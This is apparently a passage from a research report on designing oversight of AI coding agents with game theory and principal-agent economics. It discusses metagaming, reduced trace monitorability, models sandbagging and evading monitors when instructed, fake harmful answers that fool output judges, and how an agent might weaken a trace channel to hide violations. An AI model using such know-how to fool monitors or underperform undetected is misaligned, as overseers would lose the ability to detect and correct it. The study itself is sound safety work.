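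OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines verbalised metagaming as reasoning in the trace about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, instead of only about the task. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised its metagaming section to stress that it measures only the metagaming that appears in traces. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because of its findings on evaluation awareness.

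The distinction between metagaming and oversight gaming is useful because noticing a test does no harm by itself. An agent that wrote "this looks like a test" and then worked as usual would still give the company accurate rates. The company needs to know how much the agent's behavior or traces differ between tasks where it suspects a test and tasks where it doesn't, and mentions of testing alone can't show this.

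A model can also mislead one channel without any training against it or any sign of a test. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) offered more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it, and giving an answer that looks harmful but doesn't work. Many gave the fake answer, and the rates varied widely even between models from the same family.

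The study then asked models to write fake answers and gave them to eight automatic judges that looked only at outputs. The judges commonly scored these answers as genuinely harmful, and stronger models wrote more convincing ones. In the company's terms, the output judges had a high false-alarm rate for these answers, but linear probes on the activations could still detect the dishonesty. The prompts were artificial, but the models included commercial ones that nobody had trained against these judges for the experiment.

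### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Evidence about a model in wide use is much rarer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease substantial and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, even when the monitor has the full context. Forkast, a news site, gives the card's score for control over the trace as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol.

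Most of the evidence comes from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could then deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results show what the model can do when asked, but not how often it does anything similar in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text.

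OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That result alone doesn't show that Astra misbehaved less. If false alarms are rare, the number of flags is roughly the number of violations times the share the monitor catches, so flags would halve if either one halved. The drop in monitorability would matter less if the monitor relied less on the reasoning trace, but the overview doesn't say which signals produced the flags.

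A separate set of alignment evaluations also supports OpenAI's conclusion. In these, Astra did better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Violations of this kind often leave evidence in a model's actions, so the results depend less on what it writes in its trace. Behaviour probably did improve somewhat, but because Astra's trace is less revealing, the halving of flags is weaker evidence of this than it would have been with GPT-5.6 Sol.

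It is also unclear whether the loss of monitorability is adaptation, because Astra differs from its predecessor in other ways that could affect its traces. Forkast blames Astra's architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning to happen outside the text. The AI safety experts in Fortune (2026) were more cautious. They were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that others might do so even if OpenAI did not.

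To attribute the change to monitoring, OpenAI would have to compare models that differed only in whether anyone had used their traces in training or in choosing which model to release. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

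## Choosing channels against a system that responds

At its current rates, the trace reader is usually the company's better channel, but that may change once the agent adapts to being monitored. The company should therefore compare designs by how well each would work after the agent has adapted.

### Scoring a design after the response

Let V(d, r) be the value of design d when the agent's response is r. The response can be a behaviour change, a signal change or both. Ordinary experimental design picks the d with the highest value on the assumption that r stays as it is now. A company that could predict the response to each design would use the predicted r instead. Usually it can't, so it has to consider several possible responses, and it can do this in two ways:

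$$\text{worst case: } \max_{d} \min_{r \in R} V(d, r) \qquad \text{average case: } \max_{d} \sum_{r} q(r \mid d)\, V(d, r)$$

R is the set of responses that the company considers possible, and q(r | d) is the probability it assigns to response r under design d. The probabilities depend on d because some designs are more likely than others to provoke a particular response. If they didn't depend on d, the average case would be ordinary design with uncertain rates.

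Expected information gain is a poor choice for V if behaviour can change, because a design that deterred every violation would score zero bits. Cost per task doesn't have this problem. The share of violations caught is also a reasonable measure when the violation rate is the same under every design, as in the following example.

### A game between two channels

Suppose the company can read only one channel on each task. Violations continue at the same rate, but the agent's response has weakened one of the channels, and the company doesn't know which. The table gives the probability of catching a violation:

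| | Response weakens the action check | Response weakens the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read the action check | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Read the trace | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the company always reads the same channel, it does better in the worst case with the action check, which will catch at least 50% of violations, than with the trace, which may catch only 30%.

The company can do better by choosing at random. If it reads the action check on a share p of tasks, it catches 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) of violations under the first response and 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) under the second. As p increases, the first rate falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. That happens at p = 6/7, where the company catches about 0.557 of violations under either response.

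This calculation ignores the channels' different false-alarm rates. If the company counts costs, with an investigation at 1 unit and a missed violation at 5, the best mixture is still 6 in 7, because false alarms cost the same under both responses and don't affect where the two lines cross. The mixture saves at least 0.171 units per task, compared with 0.155 for always reading the action check.

The average case can favour a different design. If the company thinks the two responses are equally likely whichever design it chooses, it should always read the trace, which catches 60% of violations on average. But if it thinks that always reading the trace would make the weaker trace 80% likely, the expected share caught falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, less than the action check catches under either response.

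### Who moves first

If the company has to settle on one channel, it matters whether it chooses before or after the system responds. If it chooses before, it is guaranteed to catch at least 50%. If it chooses after and knows which channel the response has weakened, it can read the other one and catch at least 60%.

A company can sometimes move second with AI systems, because it could measure both channels on each new version of the agent and then read the stronger one. This requires some tasks whose true state the company has established independently. Its choice of channel might also affect the next version, and the company would then be moving first again.

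If both sides can randomise, it no longer matters which side chooses first in this game. A response that weakened the action check three times in seven, and the trace otherwise, would leave the company with 0.557 whichever channel it read. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets at random, and an attacker who knows the odds picks one. An and Tambe (2012) describe systems based on such games that have randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007 and scheduled US air marshals since 2009.

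In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using these games to audit training data, assign reviewers to different kinds of tasks, and decide which models to deploy where. They concede that an attacker would rarely know the full auditing strategy, but people can often learn parts of it, such as which annotators' work tends to be rechecked. They therefore treat full knowledge as a conservative assumption, since a policy that withstands partial leaks should also do well when less is leaked.

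In the two-channel game, the company can safely publish the odds of 6 in 7, because both of the agent's responses leave the company with the same result, but revealing the draw for each task would be unsafe. If the agent could tell beforehand which channel the company would read, and could respond on that task alone, the company would catch only 6/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.3 = 47% of violations, which is worse than always reading the action check.

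Keeping the odds secret helps only if the response is based on a wrong guess about them. A company that secretly always read the trace would catch 90% of violations if the response had weakened the action check, but only 30% if it had weakened the trace. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the readings affect training, because the rewards then depend on the design even if nobody describes it to the model. Secrecy also works against deterrence, since a high inspection rate can't discourage violations unless it somehow affects the agent's behaviour.

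### Games of sensor placement

Network security research offers more detailed versions of this game. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, 2018) models a network whose nodes follow a reference node, as vehicles in a convoy follow a leader. An attacker injects signals at some nodes and a detector places sensors at others. In the simplest networks, an attack's visibility to a sensor is the number of links that the attacked node's path to the reference node shares with the sensor's path.

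If the reference node joins two separate branches, a sensor on one branch can't detect an attack on the other. Whichever branches the detector and attacker choose, one of them would do better by switching, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. Pirani and colleagues therefore have the detector commit first and calculate its best placement given the attacker's reply. Such a solution always exists, but it may be of little use. With one sensor and two branches, the attacker chooses the unwatched branch and the visibility is zero. Choosing the sensor's branch at random would catch some attacks.

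*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) combines a fixed decision with a random one. The defender first decides where to put sensors such as cameras, then repeatedly draws their orientations at random while an intruder chooses a path. The score for a placement is the value of the game that follows, so a placement scores well if it allows a good random schedule. Similarly, the company first chooses which channels to pay to install, then which of them to read on each task.

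Ten cameras with four orientations each have 1,048,576 joint settings, too many for the usual method of solving such games. Bhargav and colleagues update each camera's choice separately and combine the results. Their score averages the logarithm of the probability of a miss, so it heavily rewards near-certain detection, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to catch as many intruders as possible. For example, a schedule that misses every intruder half the time and 1% of them the rest of the time scores better than one that always misses 50%, although it misses slightly more overall.

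The defender may also not know how well its sensors work. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) models a defender that estimates the detection probabilities during the game. After each round, the defender learns which path the intruder took and whether the sensors along it detected anything. A company doesn't normally get this feedback on the violations it misses.

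*A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2022) suggests a criterion between the average and the worst case. In its game, the attacker knows that a detector exists but not where it is, and neither side knows the exact strength of the network's connections. Each pair of attacker and defender choices is scored by value at risk, which is the damage that the attack will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A company could use the same method to disregard the most extreme 5% of responses, but it would need to assign probabilities to the responses.

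### Greedy selection in the worst case

With many channels, the company has to search for a good set, and greedy selection can fail badly when it aims for the best worst case. Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, give an example with four observations. In the company's terms, there are two possible responses and it can afford two channels:

| Channel | Caught under response 1 | Caught under response 2 |
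|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 1% |
| D | 1% | 1% |

Greedy selection picks C first, because adding A or B would leave the worst case at zero. It then picks D for the same reason and ends with a worst case of about 2%, although A and B together would have caught everything. The 63% guarantee no longer applies because the minimum of the two columns doesn't have diminishing returns, even though each column does.

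A cleverer search can't fully solve this problem. Krause and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best worst-case value with the same number of channels. Their alternative, SATURATE, allows the set to be somewhat larger:

1. Choose a target value that the set should reach under every response.
2. Cap the value under each response at the target, and average the capped values.
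3. Add channels greedily until this average reaches the target.
4. If this takes too many channels, lower the target. Otherwise raise it, and repeat.

Because of the cap, excellent performance under one response can't make up for failure under another. In the example, with a target of 100%, A raises the average to 50% and C raises it to only 1%, so the method picks A and then B. In general, the chosen set does at least as well in the worst case as the best set of the permitted size, but it may exceed that size by a factor that grows logarithmically.

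Krause and colleagues tested SATURATE on a city water network with 12,527 nodes and 3,424 contamination scenarios. Greedy selection made no progress on the worst detection time, because that time didn't change until the sensors covered every scenario. On rainfall data, SATURATE's designs for the worst location were much better there than designs chosen for the average, and nearly as good on average.

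Randomising makes the search easier as well as improving the guarantee. In *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, Krause, Roper and Golovin present a fast method that finds a near-optimal random schedule whenever detection has diminishing returns within each individual scenario. Bhargav and colleagues also assign each placement a value that is weakly submodular, meaning that it has approximately diminishing returns, so greedy placement keeps a guarantee. The strength of that guarantee depends on how close the approximation is.

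### The cost of changing a signal

So far we have taken the responses in the table as given. Some are more likely than others because they are easier for the system, and the company can use this to decide which channels to rely on.

Strategic classification is the study of how people change their data to get a better decision from a classifier. A loan applicant might pay off a debt, which makes default less likely, or move money between accounts shortly before applying, which may improve the score without affecting the risk of default. Researchers distinguish causal features, which affect the outcome, from gameable ones, which a person can change without changing the outcome.

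In the company's case, suppose a violation gives the agent 2 units of whatever its training rewards, and changing the reading while continuing the violation reduces that by m. Honest work gives it 0, so hiding the violation is better for the agent than stopping it if m is less than 2. If m is 0.5 for the trace and 3 for the action log, heavily penalising flagged traces produces signal change, while heavily penalising flagged actions produces behaviour change. A channel is sturdy if changing its reading loses the agent more reward than the violation gives it.

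The most robust channels are those whose readings can't change unless the behaviour does. Running the agent's program on new inputs comes close if the agent doesn't know the tests in advance, because a program that gives correct answers on a wide enough range of inputs is doing what the description asks. The wording of a trace is easier to change because the program can be the same whatever the trace contains. The wording should be harder to change on tasks that the model can't do without written reasoning, for the reason Korbak and colleagues give.

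The definition of a violation matters too. If a violation means editing a test file, a complete record of edits can improve only if the behaviour does. Under the company's broader definition, the same record could show no edits to test files while the agent violated the rules by making the tests pass in another way. A channel the agent can't change can also be useless for monitoring. For example, the agent can't change which programming language the customer asked for, but the choice of language may be unrelated to violations.

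For a model in training, m reflects how readily the change arises in training and how much it reduces reward, rather than effort in the ordinary sense. The KL penalty that Taufeeque and colleagues studied adds to this reduction. Zhou and Tao's early-answer score was evidently easy to change, since training lowered it whether or not cheating stayed common.

### The inspection game

If violations can become rarer, the company has to consider deterrence as well as detection. The inspection game describes a conflict between someone who gains from undetected violations and an inspector who would rather not pay for inspections.

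Suppose a violation is worth 2 units to the agent if the company doesn't inspect the task, and −8 if it does. Honest work is worth 0 in either case. If the company inspects a share y of tasks, a violation is worth

$$2(1-y) - 8y = 2 - 10y$$

on average. This is zero at y = 0.2. If the company inspected less often, the agent would always violate, and if it inspected more often, the agent would never do so.

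An inspection costs the company 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if it finds a violation. If violations occur on a share x of tasks, inspecting a task gains the company 5x − 1 on average. This is zero at x = 0.2, so the company would inspect nothing if violations were rarer than that and everything if they were more common. Neither side has a fixed best choice, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random, with inspections and violations each occurring on 20% of tasks.

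Now double the penalty, so that a caught violation is worth −16. The agent becomes indifferent when 2 − 18y = 0, or y = 0.111. The company's costs haven't changed, so the violation rate is still 20%. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe this as the central paradox of law enforcement. (They subtract the penalty from a gain that the violator keeps, so the first case has a penalty of 10 in their notation.)

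| | Caught violation worth −8 | Caught violation worth −16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks inspected | 20% | 11.1% |
| Tasks with a violation | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of inspections per task | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Cost of missed violations per task | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Total cost per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The harsher penalty leads the company to inspect less, and its losses from missed violations exactly cancel its savings on inspections. Cheaper inspections would help more, because an inspection cost of 0.5 would halve the equilibrium violation rate to 10%.

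If the company instead commits to an inspection rate and the agent responds to it, a rate slightly above 20% makes honest work the agent's better choice. Violations then stop, and the company loses about 0.20 per task instead of 1. With the doubled penalty, it loses about 0.11. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds the same effect in a longer game. The inspector's random schedule is the same with or without commitment, but when the inspector commits to it, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

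Penalties therefore work as expected if the company can keep its promise. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for benefit claims and loan applications, where an auditor commits to a policy and applicants decide whether to lie. Higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the auditor worse off. They also assume that applicants who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth do whatever is worst for the auditor, so there may be no optimal policy. In the company's case, auditing 20.1% of tasks costs less than auditing 21%, and 20.01% costs less again, but at exactly 20% the agent might violate on every task.

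The commitment is hard to keep, because a company that regularly refits its rule to recent data will stop inspecting once violations stop. It could avoid this by fixing the budget in advance or giving an outside body the power to inspect.

The monitor should also sample tasks for inspection independently instead of working through a quota. The 2014 version of *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on a game in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Once the visits run out, nothing deters a violation in the remaining periods.

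The required inspection rate also depends on the kind of task. If a violation gains 6 instead of 2 on some tasks, and a caught violation is still worth −8, the company needs to inspect more than 6/14, or 43%, of those tasks to deter violations. With equal numbers of both kinds, it needs to inspect about 31% of tasks overall. If it spread these inspections evenly, it would inspect the less tempting tasks more than necessary and fail to deter violations on the others.

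The company must read more tasks to deter violations if the channel misses some of them. If it investigates every flag and penalises only confirmed violations, the fraction of tasks it reads times the channel's sensitivity must exceed 0.2. It would have to read the trace on about 22% of tasks at a sensitivity of 0.9, and on about 67% at a sensitivity of 0.3.

False alarms add to the problem if the company penalises flags without confirming them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and the same 10-unit deduction per flag, the company would have to read the weakened trace on every task just to make the agent indifferent. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections with false alarms and finds that announcing the procedure still leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

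### Whether an AI system plays the game

These results assume the agent knows the design, cares about the payoffs and chooses the best response. A deployed model may have no information about the inspection rate or the penalty, and doubling either won't change its behaviour unless doing so affects its input, its training or the company's choice of model.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve programming problems and another to audit the answers. They use a weaker notion of incentive, in which a model has an incentive for a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Their equations give the same paradox as the inspection game, because stronger penalties for the solver weaken the auditor's incentive to audit.

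However, training may never reach the random equilibrium. Both models change gradually, and Agarwal and colleagues note that these changes don't generally lead to it. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards during training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut wrong answers that the model should have withheld by 52% compared with their best alternative. The experiment supports adjusting rewards as the models change, but it doesn't show that either model behaves like a rational player.

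Ishikawa and Fontanari also drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their simulated citizens and inspectors copy others who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are high or close to the gain from crime than when they are in between. If inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how behaviour spreads, and a model's training may not resemble copying.

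In Zhou and Tao's results, runs that differed only in the random seed ended with very different cheating rates, which is hard to reconcile with a single best reply. Even a company that knew all the payoffs couldn't have predicted which outcome it would get.

The assumption of a strategic player is often more plausible for people than for models. Kim and colleagues apply their games to annotators, developers and institutions instead of attributing agency to the model. A contractor paid per accepted task may well learn which work the company checks. The player doesn't have to be perfectly rational. An and Tambe report that the system for coast guard patrols in Boston uses a quantal-response model, in which attackers usually prefer better targets but sometimes make mistakes.

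If the opponent is less capable than assumed, a worst-case design may catch far fewer violations than another design would. Bhargav and colleagues defend worst-case design in their 2026 paper by arguing that detection can only improve if the intruder isn't fully rational. That is true relative to the design's guaranteed detection rate, but not necessarily relative to other designs. If the agent doesn't respond to monitoring at all, the company's 6-in-7 mixture catches 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.9 = 64% of violations, while always reading the trace would catch 90%.

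Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how likely the response is. If the system will either not respond or respond in a way that weakens the trace, the trace is the better channel as long as the chance of weakening is below 50%. This assumes that the design doesn't affect that chance. A company with some evidence about its own agent may be able to judge whether the chance is that low, but a company with no evidence has more reason to choose the mixture.

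Adding imaginary responses to the worst case can also weaken the protection against real ones. Suppose someone suggests that the agent could reduce the action check's sensitivity to 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the company plans for this, its best mixture reads the action check on only 55% of tasks, and the share of violations it is guaranteed to catch falls to 46%. If the suggestion is wrong and the agent's response weakens the trace instead, the company catches 46% of violations, when its original mixture would have caught 56%.

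## Using a signal to learn and using it to train or reward

The company has mostly used its channels to decide which tasks to investigate. It could also use the readings in training, so that the agent earns less reward for flagged work. But a channel that is good at finding violations may be bad at discouraging them, and using it to discourage them can make it less able to find them. Economists have studied how to choose signals for rewards since the 1970s, using models in which an employer pays a worker whose effort it can't see.

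### Which signals belong in a reward

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an employer should base pay on an imperfect signal of effort as well as on the result. A worker who dislikes risk would prefer a fixed wage, but a fixed wage gives him no reason to make an effort. The employer therefore lets pay vary with the result. If the employer doesn't mind risk, the best wage w satisfies

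$$\frac{1}{U'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x; a)}{f(x; a)}$$

Here x is the result, a is the worker's effort, and f is the probability of the result. The term f_a is how fast that probability changes as effort rises, U′ is what an extra unit of pay is worth to the worker, and λ and μ are constants, with μ positive. The likelihood ratio f_a/f is positive for results that effort makes more likely, so the worker earns more for those. The average of its square is the Fisher information about effort.

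If the employer also sees a signal y, the ratio becomes f_a(x, y; a)/f(x, y; a). The signal belongs in the pay scheme unless, for a given result x, this ratio is the same for every value of y. This means y has to add information about effort that x doesn't provide. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state this rule, the informativeness principle, as saying that a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. Holmström concluded that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

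In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. In the case he works out, an employer who could see the effort would pay a flat 0.25 and get an average running time of 1. If the employer sees only the running time x, the pay becomes (0.25 + 0.5x)² and the average running time falls to 0.5.

When the choice is between honest work and a violation, the company can use the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson rule. If the trace reader flags a task, the ratio is 108 when the action check also flags it and 3.8 when it doesn't. The action check therefore belongs in a reward that already uses the trace reader. Adding a copy of the trace reader's flags with random errors would not improve the reward, because the ratio would still depend only on the original flags.

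So far this is the same as the advice for learning, but some signals help with only one of the two. Suppose a third of the company's tasks use an obscure programming language, and violations occur on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. Knowing the language provides 0.037 bits of information about violations and would help the company decide where to look. But the customer chooses the language, so deducting reward for every task that uses it would penalise honest and dishonest work alike. The company could still use the language in a reward to interpret another signal, as it used the number of files opened to interpret doubt in the trace.

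A signal can also be essential to a reward even when the employer learns nothing about effort from it. Holmström notes that an employer who understands the pay scheme can work out, before reading the signal, what effort a rational worker will choose. But the worker makes that effort only because his pay depends on the signal.

The 1979 result relies on a simplification called the first-order approach. As *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* explains, this approach replaces the full comparison of efforts with a condition on small changes. Returning stored answers is a large change from honest work, so the company should check how well a signal separates honest work from the shortcuts the agent is most likely to take.

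### Choosing the monitoring and the pay together

Suppose the company gives its tasks to human contractors and monitors them through the same two channels, with the same rates. A contractor values pay at its square root, honest work costs him one unit more than a shortcut, and his pay can't go below zero. If the company pays w whenever the trace reader raises no flag, honest work is worthwhile for him when

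$$0.9\sqrt{w} - 1 \ge 0.1\sqrt{w}$$

The company has to pay at least 1.56 for each unflagged task, or 1.41 per task on average.

| The contractor earns nothing if | Average pay per task |
|---|---|
| The action check flags the task | 3.14 |
| The trace reader flags the task | 1.41 |
| Either channel flags the task | 1.29 |

Using both channels saves 0.12 compared with using the trace reader alone, so the company should add the action check only if running it costs less than 0.12.

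When the company uses both channels, the contractor earns nothing after any flag, because all three combinations that include a flag are more likely after a shortcut. Merging them into a single "flagged" rating therefore leaves pay at 1.29, but it lowers the information from 0.278 to 0.210 bits. That loss matters a lot to an investigator, because the probability of a violation is 92% if both channels flag a task and 13% if only the action check does.

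Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study this choice in general. In their model, an employer sorts performance data into ratings, attaches a wage to each rating, and pays more for monitoring when the ratings carry more information. Their motivating example is a call centre whose software turns conversations into grades such as "satisfactory". They prove that the best ratings divide the data into ranges of the likelihood ratio, with a different wage for each. If two ratings led to the same wage, merging them would save monitoring costs without weakening the incentive. When processing the data becomes cheaper, the best ratings carry more information.

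The contractor's case also shows a limit of the informativeness principle. After a flag from the trace reader, the action check changes the likelihood ratio greatly, but the contractor already earns nothing and cannot be paid less. In a separate paper, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb derive the conditions under which signals still have value when pay is limited in this way.

The worker may also have some control over the signal. In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023), the worker chooses the performance measure before the employer sets the pay. Suppose success is worth 1, effort costs the worker 0.1 and guarantees success, and a worker who makes no effort succeeds half the time. An employer who sees the actual result has to pay 0.2 to get the effort, and keeps 0.8. If the worker can choose a measure that reports success 60% as often after a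 failure as after a real success, the employer has to pay 0.5 on average for the same effort, and keeps 0.5. A coding agent doesn't negotiate, but it writes its own trace, so the company can't treat the trace as a measure that only the company controls.

### When the employer can measure only one task

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that strong rewards for work an employer can measure precisely may keep a worker from doing work that is hard to measure. The informativeness principle seems to support putting the trace in the reward, since traces provide a lot of information about violations, but the 1979 model behind it allows the worker to vary only one thing, so it leaves out this effect.

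With one task, the calculation is simple. Suppose effort e produces e units of value and costs the worker ce²/2, where c is the curvature of the cost. The employer sees e plus noise with variance s, and pays a fixed sum plus b for every unit it sees. If r is the worker's risk aversion, the uncertainty in his pay costs him rb²s/2. He chooses e = b/c, so the total gain to both sides is

$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{r b^2 s}{2} \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 + r c s}$$

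With r = 2, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the best b is 0.5 and the gain is 0.25. At b = 1 the worker would make twice the effort, but the gain would be zero because the burden of effort and risk would equal the value of the work.

Now suppose the worker has another task that the employer can't measure, and each unit of effort on it is worth v. The worker does some of both tasks without a bonus, out of pride or habit. Effort on one makes the other more tiring, to a degree k between 0 and 1. The best reward for the measured task becomes

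$$b = \frac{1 - k v}{1 + r c s\,(1 - k^2)}$$

If k = 0, this is the same as before. If k = 0.5, raising b by 0.3 adds 0.4 units of effort to the measured task and takes 0.2 from the other.

| Value of the unmeasured task (v) | Best reward for the measured task (b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss on the unmeasured task cancels the gain on the measured one, so the employer should not offer a bonus. With a more precise measurement, the employer would learn more about the measured task but should still not offer one, because s appears only in the denominator.

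The company faces a similar problem if it rewards traces that raise no flag. The trace reader measures whether a trace looks innocent, and nobody measures whether it is candid. An agent can make a trace look more innocent by leaving things out, which makes the trace less candid. The reward could therefore do more harm than good even if the trace reader was very accurate when the company tested it.

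Li and Yang add that the employer can respond by changing what it monitors. They simulate a cashier who scans items and is supposed to be friendly to customers. As the scanner data become more precise, the cashier has more reason to worry about being caught neglecting the scanning and less reason to worry about being caught being unfriendly. In the simulation, the employer should then shift resources from analysing scanner data to analysing customer feedback. By the same logic, a company whose action log has become very reliable might do best to spend its next monitoring budget on other signals.

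In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models with several tasks and many instruments besides money.

### Where workers and trained models differ

The comparison between workers and models holds best for the multitask problem. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, just as a bonus encourages whatever raises the measurement, and both can reduce unmeasured work. A model's tasks can compete without any tiredness if the changes that improve the measured score also make unmeasured behaviour less likely.

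The assumption of risk aversion fits AI training poorly, because a developer doesn't have to compensate a model for bearing risk, although noise in the reward may slow training. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral worker's actions, because the best way of sharing risk already solves the incentive problem. Setting r to zero raises b from 0.5 to 1 in the one-task example. In the two-task example, the best rewards become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the reason to offer no bonus in the last row still holds.

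Cost is another difference. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that rewards for AI agents can be unlimited, since increasing them need not cost money. A developer can also subtract as much reward as it likes, whereas a contractor's pay can't fall below zero. The developer therefore has fewer reasons than an employer to keep rewards weak, and depends more on noticing when a reward has damaged something the developer didn't measure.

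A mistake is also harder to undo when training a model than when paying an employee. An employer can cancel a bad bonus, and the worker will usually respond to the new terms. Training changes the model itself, so the effect of a bad reward can persist after the developer removes the reward. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

### Being able to monitor and using what the monitor finds

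*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes monitoring capacity from information use. Capacity is how informative the raw evidence is. Information use covers what the overseer makes public and what it lets affect the agent's later permissions and rewards.

Tian proves that greater capacity never hurts an overseer who can freely discard evidence. As with Blackwell's ordering, such an overseer can garble the better evidence to match the worse. The garbled evidence matches whether the agent complies or deviates, so the agent's incentives are also the same as under the worse evidence.

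An overseer can still do worse by revealing all the evidence. In Tian's example, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent gets 0.5 from a good investment (Tian allows any value between 0 and 1) and −1 from a bad one, while the overseer gets 1 whenever the agent invests. If the overseer reveals the truth, the agent invests half the time. If the overseer recommends investing in every good case and half of the bad ones, two-thirds of its recommendations are good, which is just enough for the agent to follow them and invest 75% of the time.

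This example proves that full disclosure can be worse, but it doesn't show how often that happens in AI monitoring. It assumes that the overseer wants the agent to invest even when the agent would lose by investing, and that both sides trust the announced policy. Tian's condition for separating learning from incentives is more useful to the company. The overseer can use its evidence without affecting the agent's current incentives only if that use doesn't change how much the agent will later gain from having complied. A company that reads traces purely for research might meet this condition, but one that reads them to decide whether to keep the agent probably doesn't, even if it never uses them to compute a reward.

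### Alignment and interpretability as joint choices

Bergemann and colleagues study how far an overseer should restrict an AI system whose goals it doesn't fully know. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and the system prefers an action that is higher by some bias b. The overseer doesn't know b exactly, so it sets a cap on the actions it allows. Mean alignment is the average bias the overseer expects. "Interpretability" here has nothing directly to do with reading activations. It refers to how spread out the overseer's beliefs about the bias are, measured by their variance σ², and a lower variance means a more interpretable system. If no likely bias is too large, the best cap is

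$$\text{cap} = 1 - \sqrt{\bar{b}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where b̄ is the average bias. Bergemann and colleagues call alignment and interpretability substitutes in the instrument because only the sum under the square root affects the cap. A system known to have a bias of 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7. So does one with an average bias of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

Reducing a system's average bias and reducing uncertainty about that bias are complements in value, meaning that progress on either makes progress on the other worth more. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the paper's formula for symmetric uncertainty makes a small reduction in variance about eight times as valuable at an average bias of 0.1 as at 0.3. An overseer gives a better-aligned system more freedom, so knowing its remaining bias more precisely gives more protection.

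At an average bias of 0.4, the formula gives the strange result that the overseer is worse off when the bias is certain. The expected loss is 0.075 if the bias is certainly 0.4, but 0.073 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The cap limits the damage when the bias is 0.5, and the overseer benefits from a less biased system when it is 0.3. This compares two ways of training a system and doesn't measure the effect of monitoring one. Monitoring that revealed whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 before the overseer set the cap would reduce the expected loss from 0.073 to 0.069.

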